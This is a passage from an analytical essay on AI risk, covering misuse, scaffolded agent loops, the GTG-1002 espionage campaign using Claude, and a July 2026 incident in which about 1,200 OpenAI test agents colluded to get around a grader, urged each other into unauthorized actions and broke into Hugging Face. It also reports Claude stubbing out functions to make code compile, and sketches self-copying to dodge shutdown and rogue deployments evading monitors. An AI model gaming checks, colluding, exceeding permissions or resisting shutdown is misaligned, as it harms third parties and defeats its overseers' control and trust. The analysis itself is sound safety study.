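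Some of these users appear to exist. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Some of the requests apparently came from state laboratories, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarized a New York Times analysis. In the same article, the Stanford biologist Drew Endy judges that current chatbots have had a fairly limited effect on the overall risk. He may well be right about the present, but the risk over the next few years depends on how quickly AI's help with physical work catches up with its help on a computer.

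The link between uplift and deaths is also uncertain. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They expected the likelihood of an outbreak to rise much less than skill, presumably because few people want to cause one and those who do face other obstacles besides skill.

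### Permanent rule by a small group

Every dictator so far has depended on other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to collect taxes, informers have to report dissent, and millions of others have to go to work. If enough of them refuse, the regime falls. AI could do much of this work instead. It could read every message, identify people who are likely to organize opposition, write propaganda for each citizen, run the administration and direct armed machines. The more of this work a ruler hands to AI, the fewer people he has to keep loyal, and in the extreme case he could rule alone.

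A ruling group could use AI to repress people even if the AI had no goals of its own. A program that flags suspicious messages is a tool, and so is a drone that attacks whatever target its operator selects. The rulers are the ones who want to stay in power, decide whom to punish and respond to new forms of resistance.

AI might also weaken ordinary people's position before any dictator appears. Most people can earn a living because their work is valuable, and they can strike or leave if their rulers treat them badly. If AI did nearly all work more cheaply, they could end up like horses after engines spread, when hardly anyone needed their labor. Inequality alone probably wouldn't produce tyranny, though, because a country that became much richer while staying democratic could redistribute the money. Weak bargaining power has not always prevented progress, either. Britain abolished its slave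 trade at considerable expense, probably more because of the moral views of people who already had power than because of any threat from the slaves. But a ruler who cannot be removed can ignore everyone's moral views, including those of other rich people.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes several ways totalitarian rule could spread across the world. AI might give totalitarian states a military and economic advantage over democracies, or it might improve surveillance and persuasion, making their system easier to export. Martin gives the example of an alliance of interest groups that uses AI to dominate industry, spreads propaganda, exploits people's reasonable fear of advanced AI, and sells surveillance systems as protection against it.

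The main obstacle to ruling with AI in place of soldiers and officials is getting into that position. Other governments, rival companies, armies and much of the public would resist. Until AI has replaced the soldiers and officials, the ruler needs the cooperation of people who can see that they will soon be unnecessary. He also needs control of the computers that run the AI, which other people probably built and maintain. A lead in AI large enough to overcome every rival at once would remove many of these obstacles, but a small lead would not.

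Keeping power is a different problem. A small ruling group can't decide how to respond to every protest on Earth. It would have to either trust more officials, which brings back the risk of betrayal, or give AI broader instructions, such as "prevent organized opposition", and let it choose the means. Those broader instructions would push the regime toward strongly goal-directed systems. Weakly agentic AI could therefore make a dictatorship much smaller and more secure than any in history, but it is less clear that it could make one permanent.

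### War between great powers

In a war, governments supply the goals, the orders and most of the weapons. AI adds speed and new capabilities. Martin discusses three ways this could make a catastrophic war more likely or more destructive.

AI could make war more likely and more destructive. If governments believe that the first country to build the most advanced AI will dominate the world, each has a reason to attack before a rival gets there, even if the belief is wrong. AI could also speed up weapons research and produce something more destructive than nuclear weapons, or much cheaper. Nuclear weapons are cheap enough for several great powers to deter one another but expensive enough that most countries and all terrorist groups lack them. A much cheaper weapon of similar power would upset that balance.

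AI could also undermine nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other partly because each can retaliate even after a surprise attack, which is called a second-strike capability. If one side develops software that can find the other's hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, the other may fear losing its weapons and fire them early in a crisis. An automated warning system that mistakes a harmless event for an attack could also prompt an early launch, particularly if commanders have only minutes to check it. Both kinds of software do only a narrow job, and either could lead to a catastrophe that neither government wants.

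Fear of retaliation remains the strongest deterrent to such a war. Leaders usually want to survive and to have a country left to govern. They can require that humans make any decision to launch, protect their retaliatory forces, talk to each other and agree to keep certain systems out of nuclear command. Great powers have avoided nuclear war with each other since 1945, but they came close several times, and AI may leave them less time to correct a mistake.

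### Could any of this be existential?

Causing a disaster and ending humanity's future have very different requirements. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three endpoints: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but have no realistic way to regain influence over their future. They note that misuse may begin with an AI system working exactly as its makers intended, but they argue that evidence for one step toward an endpoint is not evidence for the other steps.

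Extinction would be the hardest catastrophe to cause. People live on every continent and on remote islands, in very different conditions, and many would adapt. A weapon that killed 99 percent of people would still leave about 80 million survivors, far more than were alive when farming began. To cause extinction, an attack would have to reach nearly everyone, defeat quarantine and medical treatment, and leave the survivors too few or too scattered to recover. Anyone who argues that AI misuse could cause extinction has to explain why each of these protections would fail.

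To cause extinction, an attacker must also want it or be willing to risk it. Most people who use violence want to gain something, which requires that they and others survive. The states with the means to kill billions are run by people who want to stay in power. Doomsday cults are an exception. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had tens of thousands of members, a great deal of money and its own chemical and biological weapons programs, but its attacks came nowhere near killing millions. AI could help a group like that overcome its technical failures, and could put the means of mass killing within reach of smaller groups. The risk of extinction from misuse is therefore not zero, and a weapon might also kill more people than its makers expected, but extinction would still require a very unusual attacker with a very unusual weapon.

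Lasting tyranny seems a stronger candidate, because the people who cause it want it to last. Survivors of a war or an epidemic can rebuild, and no one has a reason to stop them forever, whereas a ruling group will watch for any attempt to recover freedom and adapt to it. Under the argument for negligible risk, only a goal-directed AI could be this kind of adversary. The group also doesn't have to kill everyone, or even make people poor. Under the definitions that Sienicki and Sienicki use, humanity could be permanently disempowered while people remain healthy and prosperous.

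Martin instead rates war as the biggest threat, with high severity and moderate plausibility. He gives expansionist totalitarianism moderate to high severity but low plausibility. He points out that totalitarian states are rare, and that a somewhat more authoritarian world is much more likely but would not be an existential catastrophe. He presents his ratings as first impressions, not rigorous analysis, but his point about plausibility is a good one. War is probably the more likely disaster, and there are clear examples of how it starts.

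Whether war or lasting dictatorship is the more likely existential disaster depends on how often survivors of the worst wars could rebuild and whether a regime could prevent its own collapse, and nobody knows either. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, his supporters deserted him or a foreign army defeated him. Obedient machines would remove the risk of desertion, and world domination would remove the threat of foreign armies. The ruler's death would be harder to overcome, unless medicine greatly extended his life or he found successors who wanted the same things. The two dangers may also combine, since a world war fought with AI could leave a single victor with no rival able to resist it.

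Researchers in a 2019 survey were similarly unsure. Martin reports that their median answers gave about 40 percent of the probability to war, misuse and "other" scenarios, rather than to standard AI takeover scenarios. Their median confidence in their own answers was only 2 on a scale up to 7.

### Do defenders have the same tools?

Defenders have AI too. AI Impacts notes that if AI speeds up research in general, it should also speed up vaccine development, disease surveillance and the detection of cyberattacks. Governments and large companies usually have more money, better models and more skilled people than terrorists do, and unlike terrorists they can work openly.

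Governments and companies have taken some steps to prevent such misuse. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up the discovery of medicines and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The United States has new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and a startup claims to have a model that can identify pathogens engineered with AI, according to headlines collected by Homeland Security News Wire. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Anthropic's widely available Claude Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, and that organizations must apply for access to the less restricted version.

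RAND, a policy research organization, warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI. It recommends several layers of protection, including limits on access, screening of materials, detection of misuse and a credible response. Each layer gives defenders another chance to notice an attack, and an attacker has to get past all of them.

Giving defenders the same AI as attackers does not guarantee that they can stop an attack. An attacker can choose the time and place and needs to succeed only once. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and deliver them while the disease is spreading. Defenders are better placed in computer security, where they can use AI to find a flaw and send out a repair within hours. In a war between great powers, each side's defenses may look to the other like preparations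 for an attack. One country's missile shield could convince its rival that retaliation would soon be impossible.

The reply is weakest against tyranny, because the government itself may be the attacker, and it can decide which models its citizens are allowed to use and read what they ask them. Widespread access to good AI would help people organize and resist, but it would also help anyone who wanted to make a weapon. Protecting against weapons requires somebody to watch what people do with AI, order from suppliers and build. One route to totalitarianism on Martin's list starts with such surveillance, which the world needs to stop dangerous misuse but which governments then keep and extend for other purposes.

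## When do tools, software and people together act as an agent?

A language model receives text, produces more text, and then does nothing until the next request. A short, simple program can still turn a series of these responses into the steady pursuit of one outcome.

Suppose the publisher of a gardening newsletter wants 10,000 subscribers. She writes that goal in a text file and connects a model to a scaffold, which repeats these steps:

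1. Read the goal, along with a memory file that lists every step so far and its result.
2. Send both to the model and ask for the next step.
3. Pass the answer to a tool, such as an email program, which carries it out.
4. Add the step and its result to the memory file.
5. Start again, unless the newsletter has 10,000 subscribers.

On the first pass the model might suggest writing to garden centers. By the twentieth, the memory file lists garden centers that never replied and advertisements that cost too much, so the model suggests a competition for school gardens. The loop has replaced a familiar method that failed with a new one for the same goal, which a weakly agentic system would not do. It did this even though no instance of the model lasted longer than a single answer.

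### Where the goal is

The system's goal is a line in a text file. If the publisher replaces "subscribers" with "donations" in that line, the system starts pursuing donations on the next pass, even though the model has not changed.

Removing the other parts one at a time shows what each contributes. Without the memory file, the model would still receive the goal, but it would have no record of what had failed and would probably suggest writing to garden centers every time. Without the tool, the model would still make suggestions, but nothing would carry them out. Without the stated goal, the system might still pursue it, because a good model could infer it from a long record of attempts to win subscribers.

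If the person leaves before the start, there is no goal and nothing happens. If she leaves a week after the start, the loop would carry on until the money ran out or the email company closed the account, but nobody would be there to notice if it reached 10,000 by signing people up without asking them.

### Asking a predictor what an agent would do

The same loop works with a model that only makes predictions, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI. The publisher's software could ask it, "A very capable campaigner wants 10,000 subscribers. Here is everything she has done so far and what resulted. What will she do next?" The model predicts her most probable next action, a tool carries it out, and the software adds the result to the record before asking again.

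The predictor doesn't have the goal of making the newsletter succeed, and it would give the same answers if the campaigner were a character in a novel. But the system as a whole does what the campaigner would do, to the extent that the predictions are accurate. Bengio and colleagues point out that a scientist can model agents, such as humans, without being one. They rightly take this as a reason to think that a safe predictor could still be useful, but it also means that a predictor without goals can become part of a system that has them. They would give the predictor no memory between questions, but the publisher's file restores that memory.

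One limit on this method is that the predictor has mostly learned about human campaigners, so it will tend to predict what a good human would do. The software can get around this by asking a different question. It lists many possible steps and asks, for each one, how likely the newsletter is to reach 10,000 subscribers if the publisher takes it. Then it picks the step with the highest probability. In symbols, if *h* is the history so far and *G* is the goal, it chooses the action *a* that maximizes

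P(*G* | *h*, *a*)

If the predictor's answers for three possible steps were 4, 9 and 15 percent, the software would take the third. This choice relies on the predictor's knowledge but requires only one line of code.

This system would still be an agent, but three problems would make it less capable. Somebody or something has to come up with the list of options. The chance of success after any step also depends on the steps that follow, so the predictor would have to forecast the behavior of the loop it is part of. And if the software compares a thousand options, it will often pick one whose chances the predictor has overestimated.

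Nobody can try this with a full Scientist AI yet. A guardrail that withholds dangerous answers might block the harmful versions, but anyone with a private copy of the predictor could run it without the guardrail.

### How much the software matters

The best measurements of what a scaffold adds come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and aims the player has to work out by playing. People can solve all of the games. An AI model plays through a scaffold, also called a harness, which shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves.

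OpenAI became interested in the harness, the software that connects a model to the games, because its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to discard the oldest moves. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model needed only about a sixth as much output. It also learned better during a game and stuck to a strategy more consistently. OpenAI was testing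 its own product, but the comparison used the same model and games, so the difference must come from the software.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, found a similar effect with a stronger model in September 2026. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for preserving reasoning and condensing long histories. The two scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but Astra scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's tools even when the effort was set to "none". It was also about 3.7 times as fast with those tools on the games it solved with both harnesses.

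These numbers are easy to misuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes many reports, including the outlet's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent although the two models had used different harnesses. The gap between Astra's two scores also doesn't measure how much a scaffold adds to a bare model, because both harnesses contain a loop and some form of memory. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so Astra's score on the standard harness partly reflects the absence of that reasoning. ARC Prize also notes that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite endings.

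The tests do show how much persistence depends on memory. They also differ from the case where a person writes down a goal for the model, because nobody tells the model the aim of each game. It has to infer the aim, and the memory then preserves that conclusion from one move to the next.

People cannot always read the memory. With the standard harness, Astra kept its notes in its own compressed shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which an observer can decipher with some effort. With OpenAI's tools, part of the memory is a record of reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. Someone inspecting the publisher's text file would find her goal at once, but might learn nothing from a memory that was in shorthand or hidden.

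A model can also extend its own scaffold. In a separate setup where it could run code, Astra wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added others for fighting and predicting patrols, and finally one that checked its predictions against the game.

### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

The fullest account of a large real-world project is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). In it, the software engineer Jarred Sumner describes moving the 535,496 lines of Bun, the widely used program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He finished in 11 days, using about 50 automated workflows, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year.

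Each workflow was a loop much like the publisher's. One instance of Claude did a small piece of work, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth corrected them. At the peak, 64 instances worked at once. The shared memory was a set of files, including a guide to translating patterns from Zig to Rust, which Sumner developed in a three-hour conversation with Claude before any translation started. The software often used lists of errors to decide what to do next, and at one point it had about 16,000 errors to divide up. Bun's existing tests, with over a million individual checks, defined success in a way that didn't depend on either language.

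An instance might work on only a single file, or the errors in one part of the program, so no instance had to pursue the goal of rewriting Bun. Sumner had that overall goal in mind, and the tests, the files and the order of the workflows encoded it.

Sumner's own contribution is clearest where things went wrong. Two minutes into the main translation, instances began undoing each other's work because they shared a storage system, and he had to forbid the commands responsible. Later, he asked for every part of the program to compile, or translate into a form the computer can run. Claude achieved this partly by replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which removed the errors along with the functions. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions, and the problem stopped within hours. If he hadn't noticed, the loop could have kept clearing errors while the program got worse.

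Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking impressive. The estimate of a year's work is also his own. The task suited a loop unusually well because the old program was an exact description of what the new one should do. Even so, Bun's team has had to fix 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before the move and then broke. A project without thousands of ready-made tests would need much more human judgment, or would go wrong in ways no one noticed.

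### Who did what in an espionage campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, ran Claude in a loop to attack about 30 organizations in 2025 and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that the human operators contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. The operators chose the targets, approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, and decided what to take.

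In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person worked for five to twenty minutes. Claude therefore worked roughly 18 to 30 hours for each hour of human attention.

The software around the model tracked each operation, combined its results and moved it from one stage to the next. Files preserved progress, so the group could resume after an interruption or hand work to another team. Individual model instances handled separate tasks and had no information about the campaign's purpose. The operators set that purpose, and it was largely the software that kept the campaign going.

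The percentages are rough, because Anthropic based them on the speed and volume of requests and could see only what happened on its own service. The operators couldn't rely on Claude's reports without checking them, because it often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. Anthropic regards this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though better models may reduce it.

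*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares the group with others among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, but it used about as many different techniques as dozens of groups that Anthropic rated as medium-risk. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the scaffold that let the AI carry out one stage after another. That is plausible, but a state-sponsored group has other advantages too, and a single case can't show how much each contributed. The approach has spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals and lone individuals working the same way, some with ready-made scaffolds that anyone can download. People still set the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

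### Does this bring the agency premise back?

A defender of the usual argument can reply that these combinations are agents. The espionage group and its software chose actions because they made an outcome more likely, adapted when something failed, and kept going for days. If the whole system has advanced capability, plans and an understanding of power, it may not matter which part supplies each of these. On this view, the agency premise is true even if the AI has no goals of its own, because somebody will put it in a loop.

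The objection is right that a combination of people, software and AI can be strongly goal-directed as a whole. We already talk about companies and armies as if they had goals, and a company can have goals even though its calculators have none. But counting as an agent does not settle how dangerous something is, and such a combination differs from a model with its own goals in ways that affect the danger.

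A system directed by people is easier to detect than a goal a model acquired in training, because human operators leave traces. Anthropic found the group GTG-1002 because of its sustained activity, then spent ten days banning accounts and warning the affected organizations. If a model had acquired a goal in training, investigators would have to find it in billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read directly. This advantage is limited, because the group had already broken into some of its targets when Anthropic acted, and a group that ran its own copy of a model would not leave records with any AI company.

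Human attention also limits what people can do with these systems. At the rate in the espionage campaign, one person reviewing and approving full-time could keep roughly two dozen instances busy, while an AI that made its own decisions would not have this limit. Operators can loosen the limit by approving less, but then they lose the checks that catch invented results and empty placeholders. As models improve, operators will lose less by skipping those checks, so the limit on human attention probably protects us more now than it will later.

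People also have more ways to stop a combined system. The publisher can close her program, a company can withdraw the model, and the police can arrest an operator. The model has no reason of its own to resist. But the goal is in a file and in someone's head, so an operator who loses access to one model can connect another and continue from the same file. Banning the operator's accounts slows him down, but stopping him for good may require finding him.

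These differences matter most while a person stays closely involved. Suppose the publisher leaves her loop running with a much more capable model, and the memory file contains a warning that the hosting company will close her account on Friday. When asked for the next step toward 10,000 subscribers, the model might suggest copying the whole system to another computer, since losing the account would get in the way of that goal. If the software has a tool for this and uses it, the system will have acted to preserve itself although none of its parts cared about surviving. Developers could train the model to refuse, and the publisher could limit the tools or require her approval. Whether the system seeks power then depends on those precautions as well as on what the model is like.

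The agency premise can therefore be about models or about whole systems. Applied to models, it means that training will produce some that pursue outcomes of their own, whoever runs them. The evidence from Bun and GTG-1002 gives this little support. Applied to whole systems, the premise still holds, and it would hold even if every model stayed weakly agentic, because software and people can keep a system working toward a goal.

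The surviving version supports less of Carlsmith's argument, which is about power-seeking that nobody intended. In the espionage campaign, people chose the goal, so the harm was misuse. His argument would apply to a system like the publisher's if she wrote the goal badly, gave the software powerful tools and stopped supervising it. That could lead to an accident even if the model had no hidden goal.

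## Can many moderately agentic systems add up to one strong optimizer?

The newsletter loop pursues a goal that its owner typed into a file. A group can also work toward an end that nobody gave it, more effectively than any member could. Humans took over most of the planet in roughly this way, without a plan that ran for centuries. People made slightly better tools, explored a little farther than their parents had and tried to gain some influence over their neighbors, and their children kept whatever worked. For the animals whose land they took, the result was much the same as if a single planner had arranged it.

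If many moderately agentic AI systems can combine into one strong optimizer, together they could keep adapting to humanity's defenses even if no individual model is strongly goal-directed. Whether they can combine this way depends on what working as a group adds to what each system can do alone.

### How a group can search better than its members

An ant colony can settle on the shorter of two paths to food although no ant has compared them. Many ants leave scent on the ground as they carry food home, and they tend to follow the strongest trail they come across. If one path is half as long as the other, the ants that happen to take it get home sooner, so its scent builds up faster. More ants then follow it and strengthen the scent further.

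Agents that can write messages can share much more than a trail. Suppose a project takes four discoveries in sequence, and an agent has a 0.5 percent chance of making each one in the time it has. A single agent will make all four about once in 1.6 billion attempts. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one makes all four is about one in 2.3 million.

Now suppose every agent posts its discoveries where the others can read them. The chance that at least one of the 700 makes the first discovery is 1 − 0.995<sup>700</sup>, or about 97 percent. All of them can then start on the second. The chance that the group makes all four is about 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or 89 percent. The individual agents are no better than before, and almost all of the improvement comes from the shared record.

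The numbers are invented and assume the agents' attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and miss the same things, so a real group would do worse. Assigning the copies different approaches helps, because otherwise most of them will try the same obvious idea first.

Like the newsletter's memory file, a shared record also lets a project outlast the agents working on it, so the group can pursue the outcome for a month even if no member does.

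An agent sometimes has to sacrifice its own task to make a discovery that helps other agents. For example, an agent with a 5 percent chance of completing its task might be able to perform an experiment that would end its run but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. An agent that pursued only its own task would refuse. If the group can get it to agree, the group loses 0.05 expected successes and gains three.

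### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing formed a group of this kind and attacked another company. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

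The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to retrieve a hidden piece of data using only that weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the data. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had enough computing budget to run for days. About 95 percent of the agents that later took part in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

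Late on July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed many other agents using the same internal service, and it left a request for help where they could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the agents were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

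About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and it became the group's main organizer. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this organizer.

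Useful habits spread among the agents without instruction. On July 9, one agent set up a mailbox for replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the main board had become too crowded to read. Others noticed that mailbox and copied it. By July 13, the board held more than 19,000 messages connected with mailboxes. Agents also developed rules for using shared equipment, which included named owners who could tell others to wait and a right to veto risky plans.

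These rules often failed. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another complained that a different agent's programs were blocking a shared queue and that its requests to pause had gone unanswered. At least once, an agent accidentally posted under another's name, which led some of them to start signing their messages.

### Volunteers

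The group's research depended on experiments that could ruin the run of the agent that performed them. The main organizer appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to take part. In one early experiment, an agent agreed to try something that might crash its own run and promised to report back, but it sent no further messages. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment, so hundreds of agents learned from the loss of one run.

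Many of the volunteers had already seen the answer to their task in a way they expected the grading program to disqualify, so they thought they would fail whatever they did. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then wrote in its reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If it was right about its chances, it gave up little by volunteering. But an agent with no hope of finishing its own task also gains nothing by helping others, and many of these agents went to considerable trouble to help.

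The agents did not always accept a loss to help the group. The agent that first proposed one series of experiments canceled its own at the last moment, because it judged that the others would learn too little to justify the risk to its task. Cotra sees a consistent pattern in which agents accepted a loss only when the benefit to the group was large.

### From separate tasks to a shared aim

Nobody gave these 1,200 agents a common goal. Each had its own program to examine and its own piece of data to find. But the grading program would fail every agent whose task was impossible, so a general way around the grader would help all of them. Most of the group's work before the attack went into three large projects with that purpose.

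The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this work. Agents were looking for earlier runs of the benchmark in the company's private data, which might show how the grading worked. On July 11, after one agent found a way in, the share of active agents working on the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. New coordinators appeared and divided up the work. By that afternoon, about 60 percent of the traffic on the board concerned the attack. Roughly 700 agents took part in all.

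Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 participants gave in their private reasoning, allowing more than one reason each. Ninety-seven wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 were looking for a solution or for records of other runs. Sixty-six wanted access or credentials that might be more broadly useful. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or an agreed division of labor, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

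A group of agents seeking generally useful access is a small example of instrumental convergence. An agent looking for one piece of data has little use for a stranger's credentials, but in a group with hundreds of different tasks, some agent will probably need them. OpenAI found that some agents stopped considering what would help their own task and pursued whatever might help the group.

The agents' shared aim rested on a mistake. Within a few hours of the first message, they had a way to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. They had read the benchmark's paper, which describes a second check on how an agent obtained its answer, and they spent the following days trying to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include it, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve any agent's score. The false belief spread through the message board as efficiently as the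 agents' discoveries did, and the group was much better at finding methods than at asking whether it needed them.

Agents also gave one another permission to take unauthorized actions. Many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious, but another continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought its next step would cause unauthorized harm, and says another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

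The need for many willing helpers has protected people from large human conspiracies, but it gave no protection here. A search of the records found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none that did. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, thinks one reason is that the agents were nearly all copies of the same model with similar instructions. If one copy is willing to join a conspiracy, most of the others probably are too. He suggests that a mixture of independently trained models would be more likely to include one that objects. That is plausible, but the incident doesn't test it.

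Training probably contributed as well. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work and cooperate on some tasks, and it thinks the unauthorized communication began as a generalization of that training. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. Agents trained mostly through competition might have trusted one another less.

### How the group came apart

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Nobody knows why, but Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the runs, since the agents had not discussed a point at which many of them would run out of budget. Activity fell sharply, and on July 13 Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that the attack required an emergency response but did no major damage to the company's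 systems or customers.

The group could recruit only agents that OpenAI had already launched, and OpenAI had given each of them a fixed budget. It therefore depended on people continuing to start new runs, however strongly it pursued its aim.

The record the group left behind lasted longer. In a separate evaluation, agents that had not taken part in the attack found some of the group's material and used it to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. This finally led the company to discover the incident on July 19 and 20.

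Erasing the agents' messages did not prevent a new group from forming, either. Agents had used an earlier message board in June, and OpenAI wiped it on July 6 while repairing the service that held it. The company restarted its tests on July 7, and by the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages again. The new agents had no memory of the old board, but they came from the same models and faced the same kinds of obstacles, so they found the same solution.

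### Was this halfway to a takeover?

Cotra later wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt more than 50 percent of the way to a full AI takeover. She was judging how far the agents' behavior had moved, not the probability of a takeover.

In the interview she says she thinks the change is so large because a typical cheat used to take minutes, as when a model edited the tests meant to check its work. These agents started projects that might have taken weeks, built up resources with no immediate use, and risked their own results for one another. The next step she fears is a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running on an AI company's computers that no person there started or approved. Such agents would not have the fixed budgets that limited the July group. They could recruit each new model the company trained and interfere with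 the systems that monitor them. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, they might come to control it, at a time when governments and armies depended on its products. In August 2026 she thought leading models would probably be capable of starting a rogue deployment within six months.

The incident showed that agents could coordinate in secret and break into well-defended systems, which are the early steps in this scenario. It is much weaker evidence on whether a hidden group could survive for months, win over new models or gain control of a company, and each of those steps gives people another chance to notice.

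Cotra acknowledges that the agents hardly thought about humans at all, which is important evidence on the other side. They made little effort to hide from people, and the later group that broke into OpenAI's cluster was so conspicuous that the company quickly shut it down. She suspects this was specific to their situation. The agents had built their plans around the automated grader described in a paper, and if the paper had described human reviewers, the agents might have worked just as hard to mislead them. She could be right, but this is a guess about how they would have behaved.

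Others see a badly designed test. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University. In July, a month before the detailed reports came out, Buckley argued that the AI did not want to hack anything. He said people had built a test that rewarded reaching an objective and had deliberately relaxed some of the usual security controls. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* likewise blames a task that had no answer and that the models could not quit, and warns against imagining 1,200 independent AI systems. The essayist Rao describes the dispute as one between people who see the beginnings of a machine civilization and people who see an ordinary security failure.

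The evidence supports much of this second reading. Impossible tasks clearly triggered the agents' behavior. Cotra mentions another case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent given an impossible biology task also broke out of its restrictions, so the cause does not seem specific to hacking tests. Words like "sacrifice" and "collective" in the agents' reasoning do not show that they had anything like human loyalty, since the models learned to write from human text.

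The agents were not only trying to finish their tasks. An agent that deliberately ends its own run to inform others is not trying to finish its task, and neither is one that collects credentials because somebody might need them. The agents' training to complete tasks had turned into something broader once they could talk to each other.

That description would not be very reassuring even if it were complete. Instrumental convergence applies to ordinary goals too, and here agents pursuing test scores broke into a company. The limited scope of their goals is more reassuring. An agent that wants to pass a test has no reason to keep control of anything after the test ends, unless, like some of these agents, it also works for other agents whose tests are still running.

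### Would weaker agents have done the same?

The members of this group were capable systems that could each work for hours or days on one task, invent new methods when the old ones failed, and find flaws in software that the software's developers had missed. They were patchily agentic, with strong goals that lasted only as long as a run. We can therefore learn little from the incident about whether a crowd of tidying robots could become dangerous.

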